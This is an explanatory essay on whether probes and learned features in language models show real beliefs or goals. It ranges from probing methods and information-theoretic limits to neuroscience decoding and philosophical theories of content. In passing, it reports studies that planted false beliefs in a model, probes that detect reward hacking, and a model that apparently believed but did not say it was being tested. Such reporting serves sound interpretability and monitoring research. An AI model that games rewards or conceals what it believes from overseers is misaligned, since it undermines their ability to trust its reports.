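# When a Probe or Internal Feature Represents a Belief or Goal

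## Probes, internal features and the idea of representing

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of a neural network's input from the network's internal activity alone. Researchers have built probes that predict whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, where the pieces are in a board game, or whether a statement is true. They often describe what they find by saying that the network "knows", "believes" or "wants" something. Whether such descriptions are correct depends partly on how probes work and partly on what it takes for a physical state to represent anything, which is an older question from the philosophy of cognitive science.

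*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows how the descriptions arise. The researchers tried to plant false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, such as that cakes usually bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. They had another language model write documents in which the false fact was true, and trained Llama further on 40,000 of these mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts. Then they gave the altered model pairs of statements, one false and one true, and ran a truth probe on its internal activity. For most kinds of planted fact, the probe classed the false statement as true and the true one as false, but it did so much less reliably for blatant falsehoods, such as an inverse cube law of gravity. The paper's subtitle refers to how deeply language models "believe" implanted facts, and a headline writer could fairly summarize the result as "AI believes what it was told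 about cakes".

Slocum and colleagues treat the probe as only one of three kinds of evidence, alongside how widely the model applies the planted fact and how well the fact survives challenge. Other work makes bolder claims. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) bases its title on probes that detect when a model is cheating to score well on a task. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report cases in which Anthropic's model Claude "believed, but did not say" that it was being tested.

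### What a probe takes as input

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe the steps in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes the list through a long chain of computations called layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small neural network (a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP) processes each token's list separately. The model predicts the next token using only the last token's list at the last layer, so all the information used in the prediction has to reach that list.

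In most current models, each layer computes a change to the list of numbers it receives and adds that change to the list. The running total at each token is the residual stream, and researchers usually use "activation" to mean its value at one layer and one token. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, puts the length of this list at somewhere over 10,000 numbers per token for Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model. One can treat such a list as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers.

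Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives a notation for probing. For an input *s*, the layers below some chosen point compute an activation *h*(*s*), and the layers above it turn *h*(*s*) into the output. The researcher adds a probe as a third component, which takes only *h*(*s*) as input. The probe's output does not go back into the network. Herrmann and Levinstein compare probing to using a brain scan to guess whether a person considering a claim believes it.

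### Training and testing a linear probe

The commonest kind of probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results, and squeezes the total into a probability:

p = sigmoid(w · h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation, w the list of weights, b a constant, and p the probability that the statement is true. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and training had produced w = (2, −1) and b = 0.5. A statement with activation (1.5, 0.5) would give a total of 3 and a probability of about 0.95, while one with activation (−1, 1) would give −2.5 and about 0.08. We can picture w as an arrow in activation space, with the probe measuring how far each point lies along it. Researchers call this arrow a "truth direction".

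To find w and b, the researcher runs labelled statements through the network, records the activations and adjusts w and b to reduce the cross-entropy loss, a penalty that grows as the probe gives less probability to the correct label. Slocum and colleagues used 200 true and false quiz items and took activations from the final token at layer 35. A cruder method skips the adjustment, subtracts the average activation of one class from that of the other and uses the difference as w. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) uses this method to build a direction for the correctness of answers from fifty labelled examples.

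Success on the training examples is worth very little. With as many weights as a large model's activations require, a linear probe can fit a few hundred or even a few thousand examples perfectly, whatever labels the researcher assigns, because almost any division of so few points in so many dimensions has a flat boundary that respects it. Researchers therefore score the probe on held-out data, meaning examples it did not see in training, and preferably on examples of a different sort. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained truth probes on 800 true and 800 false statements, with a penalty on large weights. They chose which layers to use partly by leaving out one whole dataset at a time and checking how well the probe ranked its true statements above its false ones. A probe that passes shows that truth, or something that goes with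 truth in all those datasets, is decodable from the activations. (How much information this amounts to, and what a fair baseline would be, are matters for the next section.)

Two details of Sturgeon and colleagues' procedure are reasons not to treat the truth direction as a fixed gauge inside the model. Chat formatting shifted the probe's absolute scores, so they compared scores with one another instead of interpreting any single score on its own. They also found that some kinds of further training rotated the direction. After training that made a model broadly misaligned, the new probe's direction had a cosine of about 0.58 with the old one, an angle of roughly 55 degrees, yet the old probe still detected the changes they were measuring. Two quite different directions can therefore serve as probes for the same property, and accuracy alone does not show which of them, if either, the network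 relies on.

### Features found without labels

With a probe, the researcher picks the property first and then searches for a direction that predicts it. Other methods reverse the order. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild activations out of a large stock of components, under the constraint that only a few may be active at once. It approximates each activation as

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

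where each d is a learned direction and nearly all the strengths f are zero. Only afterwards does anyone look at the inputs that activate a component and give it a name. Chalmers describes the largest example in Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, which had 34 million components, about 100 of them active at a time. One responded to text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, Claude talked about the bridge obsessively.

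Because a probe's labels come from outside the network, it can pick out a direction that the rest of the network doesn't use. A sparse component comes from the network's own statistics, but its name may be wrong. For example, the bridge component also responds to other bridges. Just under half of the components in that study seemed interpretable, and Claude itself did the interpreting. Chalmers raises a subtler problem about a component named "sycophancy", which is active when the model flatters its user. Someone can flatter without having the concept of flattery, so the component may mark a trait of the model rather than something the model represents.

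Some methods fall in between. Collin Burns and colleagues found a truth direction without labels by using the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true, though they still decided in advance what sort of thing to look for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues go further towards open-ended reading. They train two language models together, one to describe an activation in words and the other to rebuild the activation from that description, based on how closely the result matches the original. This training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so the team checked its case studies by independent means.

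### Neurons, directions and patterns

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the physical or numerical state that represents something, from its content, which is what it represents. In the printed sentence "snow is white", the ink is the vehicle and the content is that snow is white. A neural network has several candidate vehicles. The smallest is the neuron, a single unit in the middle of an MLP, whose activation is one number. A direction in activation space, such as a probe's w, draws on many numbers. So does a component of a sparse autoencoder, but its direction is learned without labels. Harding prefers a larger vehicle, the whole pattern of activations that a network produces across all the inputs of a task.

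For years, most researchers thought neurons were the least promising of these. Early studies had found neurons that responded to seemingly unrelated things. The best known, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation was superposition, in which a network that has more concepts to store than neurons spreads the concepts across shared neurons. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* disputed this. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire and had helped produce the early evidence, estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, taken separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI had estimated that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable. The new estimate depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts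 as one job, and the essay presents it as a working hypothesis.

Other studies supported this view within weeks. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert-layer neuron activations in a related model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%, though they grant that some neurons do have several unrelated roles. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, an Anthropic study, looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what makes them fire. For example, one neuron that fires for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel, pushes the model towards the word "John" in both cases. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Earlier in the year, Arora, Wu and colleagues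 (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as those of sparse autoencoders.

The objections so far concern scale and completeness. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a greater number, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest. The number of neurons affects how easily a person could follow a computation, but the study does not test the 90% estimate. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* finds that neurons are a poor basis for explaining AlexNet, an image network, because its representations are spread over many units. But AlexNet is an old design, and Cammarata attributes much of the mess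 in early image models to old designs.

Individual neurons are now serious candidates for representing single concepts, but that doesn't make them candidates for representing beliefs, because the content of a belief is a whole proposition. Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, even though the neurons involved are mostly interpretable individually. In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, classifiers trained on labelled examples usually detected harmful text better than neurons that a Claude agent or a simple similarity search had selected.

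### Two senses of "representation"

In machine learning, "representation" often just means an intermediate activation. In that sense, every state of every layer is a representation, so saying that a network has one for cake temperatures adds nothing. Harding contrasts this with how philosophers of cognitive science use the word. For them, a representation has content and explains what the system does, because the system would have failed at the task if it had not represented the property.

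Harding's example is a network that classifies sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical and wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A possible explanation is that the network treated "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation makes sense only if some internal state can stand for a word's part of speech and can do so incorrectly. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, likewise hold that a representation differs from a mere effect of the input in that it can be wrong. Philosophers dispute where the standard of correctness comes from, and a later section covers the main answers. From here on, this report uses "representation" in the philosophers' sense and "activation" for any other internal state.

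### Beliefs, goals and three questions

In ordinary usage, a belief is a state that represents the world as being a certain way and guides action accordingly, and a goal is a state that sets an outcome for action to bring about. Chalmers gives the example of a thermostat, which in a minimal sense represents that the room is at 60 degrees and aims at 70. Chalmers also distinguishes beliefs that a person holds even while asleep from judgements that are active at the moment. In a neural network, the weights would store such beliefs and the activations would carry the judgements, so a probe on activations detects at most a current judgement.

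Anyone who concludes from a probe that a model believes a sentence is answering three questions at once: whether the internal state represents anything, what it represents, and whether the representation is a belief or a goal. Any one of these answers can be wrong even when the other two seem right.

*Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (Ghosh, 2026) gives a reason for caution about whether a probed state represents anything. Models from four families endorsed 41% to 89% of the false beliefs of the period when told to answer as a European scholar of the year 1500, compared with 3% to 6% without the role. The truth probe's scores shifted along with the answers, but removing the truth directions from the activations reduced the role's effect on the answers by at most 13%. In these cases, the direction looks more like a by-product of the role than something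 the model uses to answer.

Even an accurate probe leaves open what the state represents. Sturgeon and colleagues, who call "belief" an operational shorthand, allow that their probes may track how coherent a statement is or how likely it is to appear in text. Slocum and colleagues met the same difficulty with apparent disbelief. In a smaller Llama model, they trained a second, stricter probe that separated all but the most plausible planted falsehoods from truths. When they analyzed the probe, they found that it relied partly on a feature for how normal a text is, and representing a text as unusual would not be evidence of disbelieving it. They suspect that the probe was exploiting the surprised tone of the planted documents.

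The same proposition can be the content of a belief or a goal. Chalmers points out that a system may register that banks often deny loans to members of some group, or may have that as its aim, and a probe that detects only the proposition cannot distinguish the two. It is also not obvious how to train a probe to detect the aim. A researcher can label statements as true or false by checking the world, but labeling goals would require independent knowledge of what the system is trying to do, which is usually what the researcher wanted to find out.

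## What a successful probe shows by itself

If a truth probe scores well on statements it has not seen, the activations carry information about truth in the information-theoretic sense. This result is weaker than it sounds, and much of the research on probing methods since 2019 has tried to determine how much weaker.

### Information in bits

Information theory measures uncertainty as entropy. For a property Z with possible values z, the entropy in bits is

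H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

If half the statements in a collection are true and half are false, H(Z) is 1 bit. If 90% are true, it is only about 0.47 bits, because someone who always guesses "true" will usually be right. The mutual information between Z and an activation h is the amount by which knowing h reduces the uncertainty about Z:

I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h)

where H(Z|h) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows h.

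Nobody can calculate H(Z|h) directly for a real network, since that would require the true probability of each label given every possible activation. A probe provides a bound instead, as Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) show in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. The probe's average cross-entropy loss, in bits, is the sum of two terms:

loss = H(Z|h) + average KL divergence

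The KL divergence measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. The loss therefore cannot be lower than H(Z|h), which gives

I(Z;h) ≥ H(Z) − loss

In the balanced collection, H(Z) is 1 bit, so if a probe has a loss of 0.4 bits, the activations must carry at least 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 bits about truth. (A probe that gives the correct answer a probability of about 0.76 every time has this loss.) The missing 0.4 bits may be real uncertainty or may come from the probe's own errors, and the loss alone isn't enough to tell which. Most training software uses natural logarithms, in which case a reported loss of 0.4 would be about 0.58 bits, and the guarantee would shrink to 0.42 bits. The guarantee also covers only inputs like those in the test, and a small test set gives only an estimate of it.

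Since this is a lower bound, a high loss proves very little. If a probe does no better than chance, its loss is 1 bit and the lower bound is zero, but a better probe might still extract the whole bit. Pimentel and colleagues concluded, against common practice, that anyone who wants to measure information should use the most accurate probe available, however complex, because it gives the tightest bound.

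Harding uses the same bound and says that a pattern of activations bears information about a property when some probe's loss falls below a chosen threshold. This is only the first of Harding's three criteria for representation. The system must also use the information, and it must be possible for the pattern to misrepresent the property.

### Why information is cheap

A network computes its activations from the input alone. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, implies that such a computation cannot add information about anything:

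I(Z;h) ≤ I(Z;s)

where s is the input text. No layer can carry more information about a sentence's grammar, topic or truth than the sentence itself did. Pimentel and colleagues went further and showed that the two sides are equal if the network never gives two sentences the same activations. In that case every layer carries exactly as much information about every property as the input, and measuring the amount reveals something about language but nothing about the network.

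In 2020 the "if" was an assumption, though a mild one. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved it in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* for the kind of transformer most language models use. They showed that, with probability one over random starting weights, different prompts lead to different activations at the last token, and that this remains true after any finite number of ordinary training steps. They also compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts in several models, about five billion pairs, and found no two the same. Their algorithm rebuilt 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from the activations of GPT-2 Small without error, in about 28 seconds on average. It needed the activations at every token, although in principle those at the last token are enough. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that the remaining difficulty is to recover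 the prompt efficiently.

Whether a statement is true depends on its wording and the facts of the world. An untrained network with random weights gives each statement its own activation, so its activations carry the full bit of information about truth, which a long enough lookup table could decode. But nobody would say that such a network believes anything, so high mutual information I(Z;h) between truth and activations cannot by itself make a state a representation, let alone a belief.

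The main difference between the lookup table and an ordinary probe is that the table would be useless for statements it did not list. When a linear probe learns from a few hundred statements and succeeds on new ones, it shows that the activations make the property available in a simple, regular form. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this reading of probing results. They call this availability "ease of extraction" and say that researchers should define it properly, but they do not attempt a definition themselves.

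### Succeeding for the wrong reason

A good score can mislead even as evidence that the network holds the information in a simple form, because the probe may have learned the task by itself, with the network contributing little beyond the identity of the words. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict the part of speech of English words from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. They then gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same one wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict these tags. Random tags follow no linguistic pattern, so a probe can do well only by memorizing which word has which tag. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the random one.

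| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task. But the large one could learn nearly any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3% accuracy is little evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer reduced this problem, but dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not do so reliably.

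Control tasks soon attracted criticism. Pimentel and colleagues pointed out that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes for selectivity means choosing ones that are bad at memorizing. They saw no reason to penalize memorization, since knowing a language consists partly of having memorized facts about words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raised a different problem. It tested a method that prompts the language model itself to do the labelling, and the method reached 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags. This made it the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite. The study therefore questioned the assumption that a probe's success with random labels must come entirely from the probe itself.

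Researchers still use control tasks, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents them as the baseline for probe performance. A control task tests only for memorization, so a probe can have high selectivity even if it is responding to a different property that usually accompanies the intended one. The survey therefore goes too far when it takes high selectivity to indicate that the activations "genuinely" encode the intended property.

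Such coincidences are probably the hardest problem for probes of abstract properties. If two properties have the same value on every example, any probe has the same loss for both, so more examples of that kind won't separate them. Truth is easily confused with other properties in this way. Slocum and colleagues' stricter probe relied partly on how normal a text was, and some truth probes fail on negated sentences. The remedy is to collect examples on which the properties differ or to hold the suspected confound constant.

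*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests probes that predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will still lead to the right answer after the researchers copy it into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position and trained new probes on the shuffled labels. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure (0.5 is chance). All 50 probes the study highlights beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. This rules out position as the full explanation, but it can't rule out a confound that nobody has thought of.

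A third possibility is that the model's training had little to do with the result. Hewitt and Liang replaced ELMo's trained layers with an untrained network that mixed ELMo's word embeddings at random. A linear probe on this network got 96.3% of parts of speech right, against 96.6% for ELMo's second layer. The accuracies were nearly equal, but selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the second layer, which suggests that the probe on the untrained network relied much more on recognizing individual words.

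Pimentel and colleagues made a similar comparison in bits. English parts of speech had an entropy of 3.61 bits in their data, and their probe on BERT, a language model from Google, had a loss of 0.23, so BERT's activations carry at least 3.38 bits about part of speech. The loss was 0.39 with fastText, which gives each word a single list of numbers regardless of its sentence, so BERT's sensitivity to context added only about 0.16 bits. BERT did better than fastText in just five of eleven languages. In Turkish, it appeared to carry 0.13 bits less. It cannot actually carry less, because its activations determine which word they came from, and fastText's numbers depend only on the word. The negative figure reflects the shortcomings of the probes, and small differences between layers or models are suspect for the same reason.

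### Properties that the task does not need

Even if a probe passes all these checks, its success does not show that the network computes the property because its task requires it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then probed the networks with new sentences in both tenses. The probes identified the tense about as well as in networks trained on an ordinary mixture. For one design, the figures were 78.4% and 80.4%, where guessing would give 50%. The results for singular and plural subjects and objects were similar.

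Much of this information came from word embeddings already trained on other text. When the networks started with random embeddings instead, probe accuracy on tense fell to just over 60%, which was still above chance and about the same whether or not the training pairs varied in tense. In a final experiment, networks learned to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter *c* at random into half the strings, where it had no effect on the answer. Probes could still detect the *c* well above chance, though less well in smaller networks, perhaps because these had less capacity for irrelevant detail.

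Ravichander and colleagues concluded that probes should not be used to identify the information a model relies on. They studied small networks of a kind that transformers have since replaced. Their result is harder to restate for a modern language model, because it learns to predict text of every sort and nearly any property of text is useful for that somewhere. The result still fully applies when we ask whether the model relies on a property to answer a particular question. A property that helps to predict the next word in a novel may be just as decodable while the model does arithmetic, without affecting the answer.

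### The same inference in neuroscience

Neuroscientists were already debating a very similar inference. They use functional MRI to measure blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels, and train classifiers to predict from the pattern what a person is seeing. Many then say that the brain region represents what the classifier predicts. This assumes that if researchers can decode information from neural activity, that is strong evidence of what the activity represents. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) call this principle the "decoder's dictum" and argue that it is false, because researchers rarely know which information the classifier is using.

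Ritchie and colleagues draw their best evidence from brain areas that neuroscientists already understand well. The primary visual cortex (V1) has columns of cells that respond to the orientation of edges. Classifiers can decode orientation from fMRI scans of V1, but the voxels are too coarse to resolve the columns, and researchers disagree about why decoding works. The classifier may pick up slight unevenness in how voxels sample the columns, or it may respond to activity caused by the edges of the picture. One study they cite decoded the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from V5/MT+, so choosing the area with the higher score would miss the one that specializes in motion. Classifiers can also fail to decode information that is present. In macaques, fMRI classifiers could not identify individual faces from an area where recordings of single cells show that the information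 is strong.

Other work supports this scepticism. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* reports a simulation in which the binary code of numbers was decoded from their decimal features. Decoding succeeded because the two codes correspond systematically, but a system that uses one need not use the other. *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations* argues on conceptual grounds that decoding does not show which patterns represent which categories. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), neuroscientists who write about decoding, hold that neural activity represents something only if its function is to convey that information to other regions, which use it to produce successful behaviour.

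Not all of the argument carries over to artificial networks. A researcher can read every number in a language model's activations exactly, so the blurring of fMRI has no counterpart. Linear probes are also better motivated. Each neuron in a transformer's MLP starts by computing a weighted sum of its inputs, as a linear probe does, so one neuron in the next layer could in principle read whatever a linear probe can. But Ritchie and colleagues' main objection is that linear classifiers are "greedy". Given enough measurements, such a classifier will usually find some combination that separates the examples, whether or not the brain uses that combination. The same worry applies to a language model, whose activations contain thousands of numbers for each token.

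### Information, usable format and actual use

In *Use and usability* (2026), Baker, Lange and colleagues sort the many meanings of "representation" into three levels. Each level supports some explanations but leaves other questions open.

| What a representation must have | Typical evidence | What this can explain | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Any reliable statistical dependence | What an observer could learn from the state | Which of several correlated properties is the content, and what would count as an error |
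| Useful information or a usable format | A simple probe for a property relevant to the task | How the system *could* perform the task | Whether the system performs it that way |
| Actual use | An intervention that changes later processing or behaviour | How the system *does* perform the task, and why it made a particular mistake | The exact content and format, and the value of information not yet in use |

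On the information level, a state represents whatever it carries information about, so it cannot misrepresent anything. Baker and colleagues give the example of a person who wears prism glasses that flip the image and reaches to the wrong side of an object. The person's visual system carries as much information about the object's position as anyone else's, so the amount of information cannot explain the mistake. The information level also doesn't determine which one thing a state is about. A cell in V1 that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one carries information about edges in the image, boundaries between objects and the texture of surfaces, so on this level it represents all of them.

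A successful linear probe belongs on the level of usable format, which concerns how much information a simple decoder can extract. That amount can rise through successive stages of processing, even though the total information can only fall. The retina already carries all the visual information that the brain will have about an object's identity, but in a tangled form that simple decoders can't use. Later stages of vision lose some of this information and make the rest easier to use. The same is true of a language model's layers. The level of usable format also allows for mistakes. If a brain area's task is to find faces and it responds to an electrical socket as it does to a face, it is misrepresenting the socket. On the information level, it would just represent "face or socket".

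But that verdict depends on an assumption about the area's task, and the choice of a linear probe depends on another about what the rest of the system can decode. Researchers make both assumptions, and the data don't settle whether they are correct. An easily decodable state may also have no effect on anything. Only evidence that the system uses the state can address this, and it usually comes from interventions such as ablation, which removes information from an activation. Such evidence can miss information that is stored but not yet used. For example, someone who has memorized a foreign phrase by sound, without understanding it, has stored something that will matter only once they learn the language.

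A probe alone supports only a claim about usable format. Someone who says that a model believes a statement is making a claim about actual use, because beliefs guide what their owner does. Baker and colleagues insist that each standard suits different research and that actual use is no better than the others. This seems right for the word "representation", which has several legitimate uses, but the levels are not interchangeable when the claim is about belief. In an informal poll that Baker and colleagues ran at a neuroscience conference in 2024, some researchers said that they thought about representations in terms of use but published results about usable format, and none reported the reverse.

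### Contradictions and paradoxes in Gemma 3

In *When Language Describes the Impossible* (August 2026), Lee reported a probe result but explicitly declined to draw the stronger conclusion. Lee wrote 85 prompts based on 17 philosophical cases, such as the square circle and the sentence "This sentence is false." Each case had four versions that were contradictory, paradoxical or otherwise puzzling, and one coherent version, such as a square drawn inside a circle. Lee then had Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, classify each prompt, and recorded its activations just before it answered.

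Linear probes separated the coherent statements from the rest with a balanced accuracy of up to 0.79, at layer 18. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on the two classes, so guessing gives 0.5 even though four-fifths of the prompts were not coherent. Lee put all versions of a case in either the training data or the test data, so that the probe could not succeed by recognizing a reworded example. Classifiers given only the length of the prompt or the words in it got no higher than 0.54. When Lee shuffled the labels within each case, the probes rarely did as well as they had with the real labels (p = 0.018, after correcting for the number of layers tested).

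These are better controls than many probing studies have, but Lee does not claim that Gemma has a representation of impossibility or a direction for falsehood. A false statement can be coherent, so the probe was not testing for falsehood. Some puzzling statements also describe nothing impossible. For example, the ship of Theseus, whose planks are all replaced one by one, only raises a question about identity. Lee also wrote every coherent statement as a control, so the probe may have detected something about how the controls were written. Lee concludes that probing "establishes accessibility, not use".

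The model's answers are another reason for caution. Gemma called 58 of the 85 prompts paradoxes, including 8 of the 17 coherent ones. If we count only whether it treated a prompt as coherent, its balanced accuracy was 0.67, compared with 0.79 for the probe. The study is small and the comparison is rough, but coherent prompts seem to have been easier to identify from the activations than from the answers. Either the model didn't use some of the information the probe found, or the probe detected something other than coherence.

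### Questions that decoding answers

Sometimes a researcher wants to know where in a model a property takes a usable format, and probing each layer in turn shows where it becomes easy to read. In Lee's study, balanced accuracy was at chance in the embeddings, 0.69 at layer 12 and 0.79 at layer 18, so some computation in between made the distinction more accessible, whatever that distinction was. Baker and colleagues describe a similar finding in an image network trained only to name objects, where linear probes could recover an object's pose from the middle layers but not from the input or output layers. Hypotheses like these can be proved wrong, because if no linear probe can find a property at a layer, despite enough data and careful training, then the property is not there in linear form, though it may be there in another.

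Decoding also shows what another system could do with the activations. Someone who plans to train a new classifier on top of an existing network needs to know what that classifier will be able to read, whether or not the original network ever used it. Ravichander and colleagues consider this a proper use of probes. Brain-computer interfaces, which turn neural activity into movements of a cursor or a robotic arm, likewise rely on signals that a simple decoder can read. For privacy, the presence of the information is enough to create a risk. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that a company that stores a model's activations is in effect storing the user's text, since anyone with the model and enough computing power can recover it.

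A probe can also be useful for monitoring even if the signal it detects is a by-product that plays no part in the model's decision. A developer who wants to catch a model cheating on its tasks, as Goodfire does with its probes, needs a signal that reliably accompanies cheating, even when the tasks change or the model receives further training. The developer can check this by testing the probe on new tasks and retrained models.

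## Accounts on which use makes a state a representation

Unlike a monitoring signal, which only has to be reliable, a representation must also be capable of being wrong, and correlation alone cannot explain how it could be. Suppose that a mental state is about cats if cats always cause it. Joan sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. Because a fox has now caused the state too, the theory implies that the state means "cat or small fox". That is true of the animal in front of Joan, so she has made no mistake. The same reasoning would make every apparent error correct. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, after the "or", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) uses Joan's case to introduce it.

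Replacing "always cause" with a looser statistical link does not help. As Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, points out, for any state R and any two conditions C₁ and C₂,

P(C₁ or C₂ | R) ≥ P(C₁ | R)

If we choose the content that R makes most probable, two conditions joined by "or" will always be at least as probable as either one alone. For example, a direction in a language model might respond to true statements and also to false ones written in the style of an encyclopedia. Its best correlate would be "true or encyclopedic", so responding to either kind of statement would never count as an error.

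In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) apply this problem to the "Platonic representation hypothesis", which holds that large models come to share the same representations because they are all approximating the same reality. The evidence for the hypothesis comes from comparing which inputs different models treat as similar. Landau and Keren reply that two models can match in this respect even if nothing determines what their states are about. They also cite Gröger and colleagues, who found that much of the reported match disappeared once they corrected for chance similarities, which become more common as models grow.

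### Functions as a standard of correctness

Most answers to the disjunction problem use the biological notion of function. A damaged heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, which is why we can say something is wrong with it. On the usual view, a part's function is the effect for which selection favoured parts of that type. If an internal state can have a function in this sense, it can also fail to perform it, and misrepresentation may consist in that failure. Philosophers call theories of this kind teleosemantics.

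An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives Larry Wright's formula, on which the function of X is Z if Z is a result of X's being there and X is there because it results in Z. Wright later conceded that the formula is too loose. If a man grips an electrified pole and the current stops him from letting go, his grip persists because it conducts electricity, but conducting electricity is not its function. Later versions of the formula therefore require a process of selection. This process can be learning instead of evolution, but it must not depend on anyone's intentions, because the theory would then be explaining content by appeal to more content.

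The standard test case is a simplified frog. When something small and dark moves across a certain part of its visual field, a cell in its retina fires and its tongue darts to that spot. In the wild the thing is usually a fly, but a pellet on a fine wire triggers the same response. The firing might mean "fly", "food", "small dark moving thing" or even "a certain pattern of light on the retina". A frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake on only some of these readings.

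### Dretske: indicators that learning recruits

Fred Dretske based his account of representation on indication. A state indicates a condition if, in suitable surroundings, the probability of the condition given the state is 1. Indication can't be false, because a state that occurs without the condition does not indicate it. Dretske therefore said that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating, and that it misrepresents when it fails to perform this function.

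In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske gave learning a central role. Suppose an animal has an internal state that indicates whether a peanut is on its left or its right. At first the state has no effect on which way the animal reaches. When the animal happens to reach the correct way it gets the peanut, and the reward strengthens the connection between the state and the movement. That connection grows because of what the state indicates, so the indication helps to explain why the state now controls reaching. Dretske called it a "structuring cause" of the later behaviour. (William Ramsey has objected that even a recruited indicator is only a relay.)

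Dretske had already found a difficulty in some ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull the bacteria along the earth's magnetic field and down to sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria may swim up to their deaths. This looks like a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have performed it perfectly. In 1986 Dretske replied that determinate content requires a creature that can keep learning new ways to detect the same distant thing, because then no fixed list of nearby signs could be the content instead. Critics object that this would exclude innate perception, and Dretske later seems to have dropped the requirement, except for the kind of content that explains behaviour.

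The frog's reflex is innate. Dretske allowed that evolution could give the frog's cell the function of indicating something, but whether it indicates prey or small dark things is as unclear as the choice between oxygen and magnetism. He also denied that what an innate state of this kind indicates explains the movement it causes.

### Millikan: what the consumer needs

In her 1984 theory, Ruth Millikan looked at what happens after the signal. On this account, a representation passes from a producer to a consumer, and evolution or learning has shaped the two to work together. For example, a beaver that senses danger slaps its tail on the water, and other beavers dive. To find the content of the splash, we first ask what diving did for past beavers that explains why the response survived. It got them away from danger. We then ask what had to be true for diving to have that effect. Danger had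 to be nearby, so the splash means that there is danger nearby.

The splash need not be a reliable sign of danger. Beavers may dive at false alarms most of the time, as long as the dives that explain why the habit survived happened when there was danger. This removes Dretske's condition of probability 1 and the need to say which surroundings are suitable.

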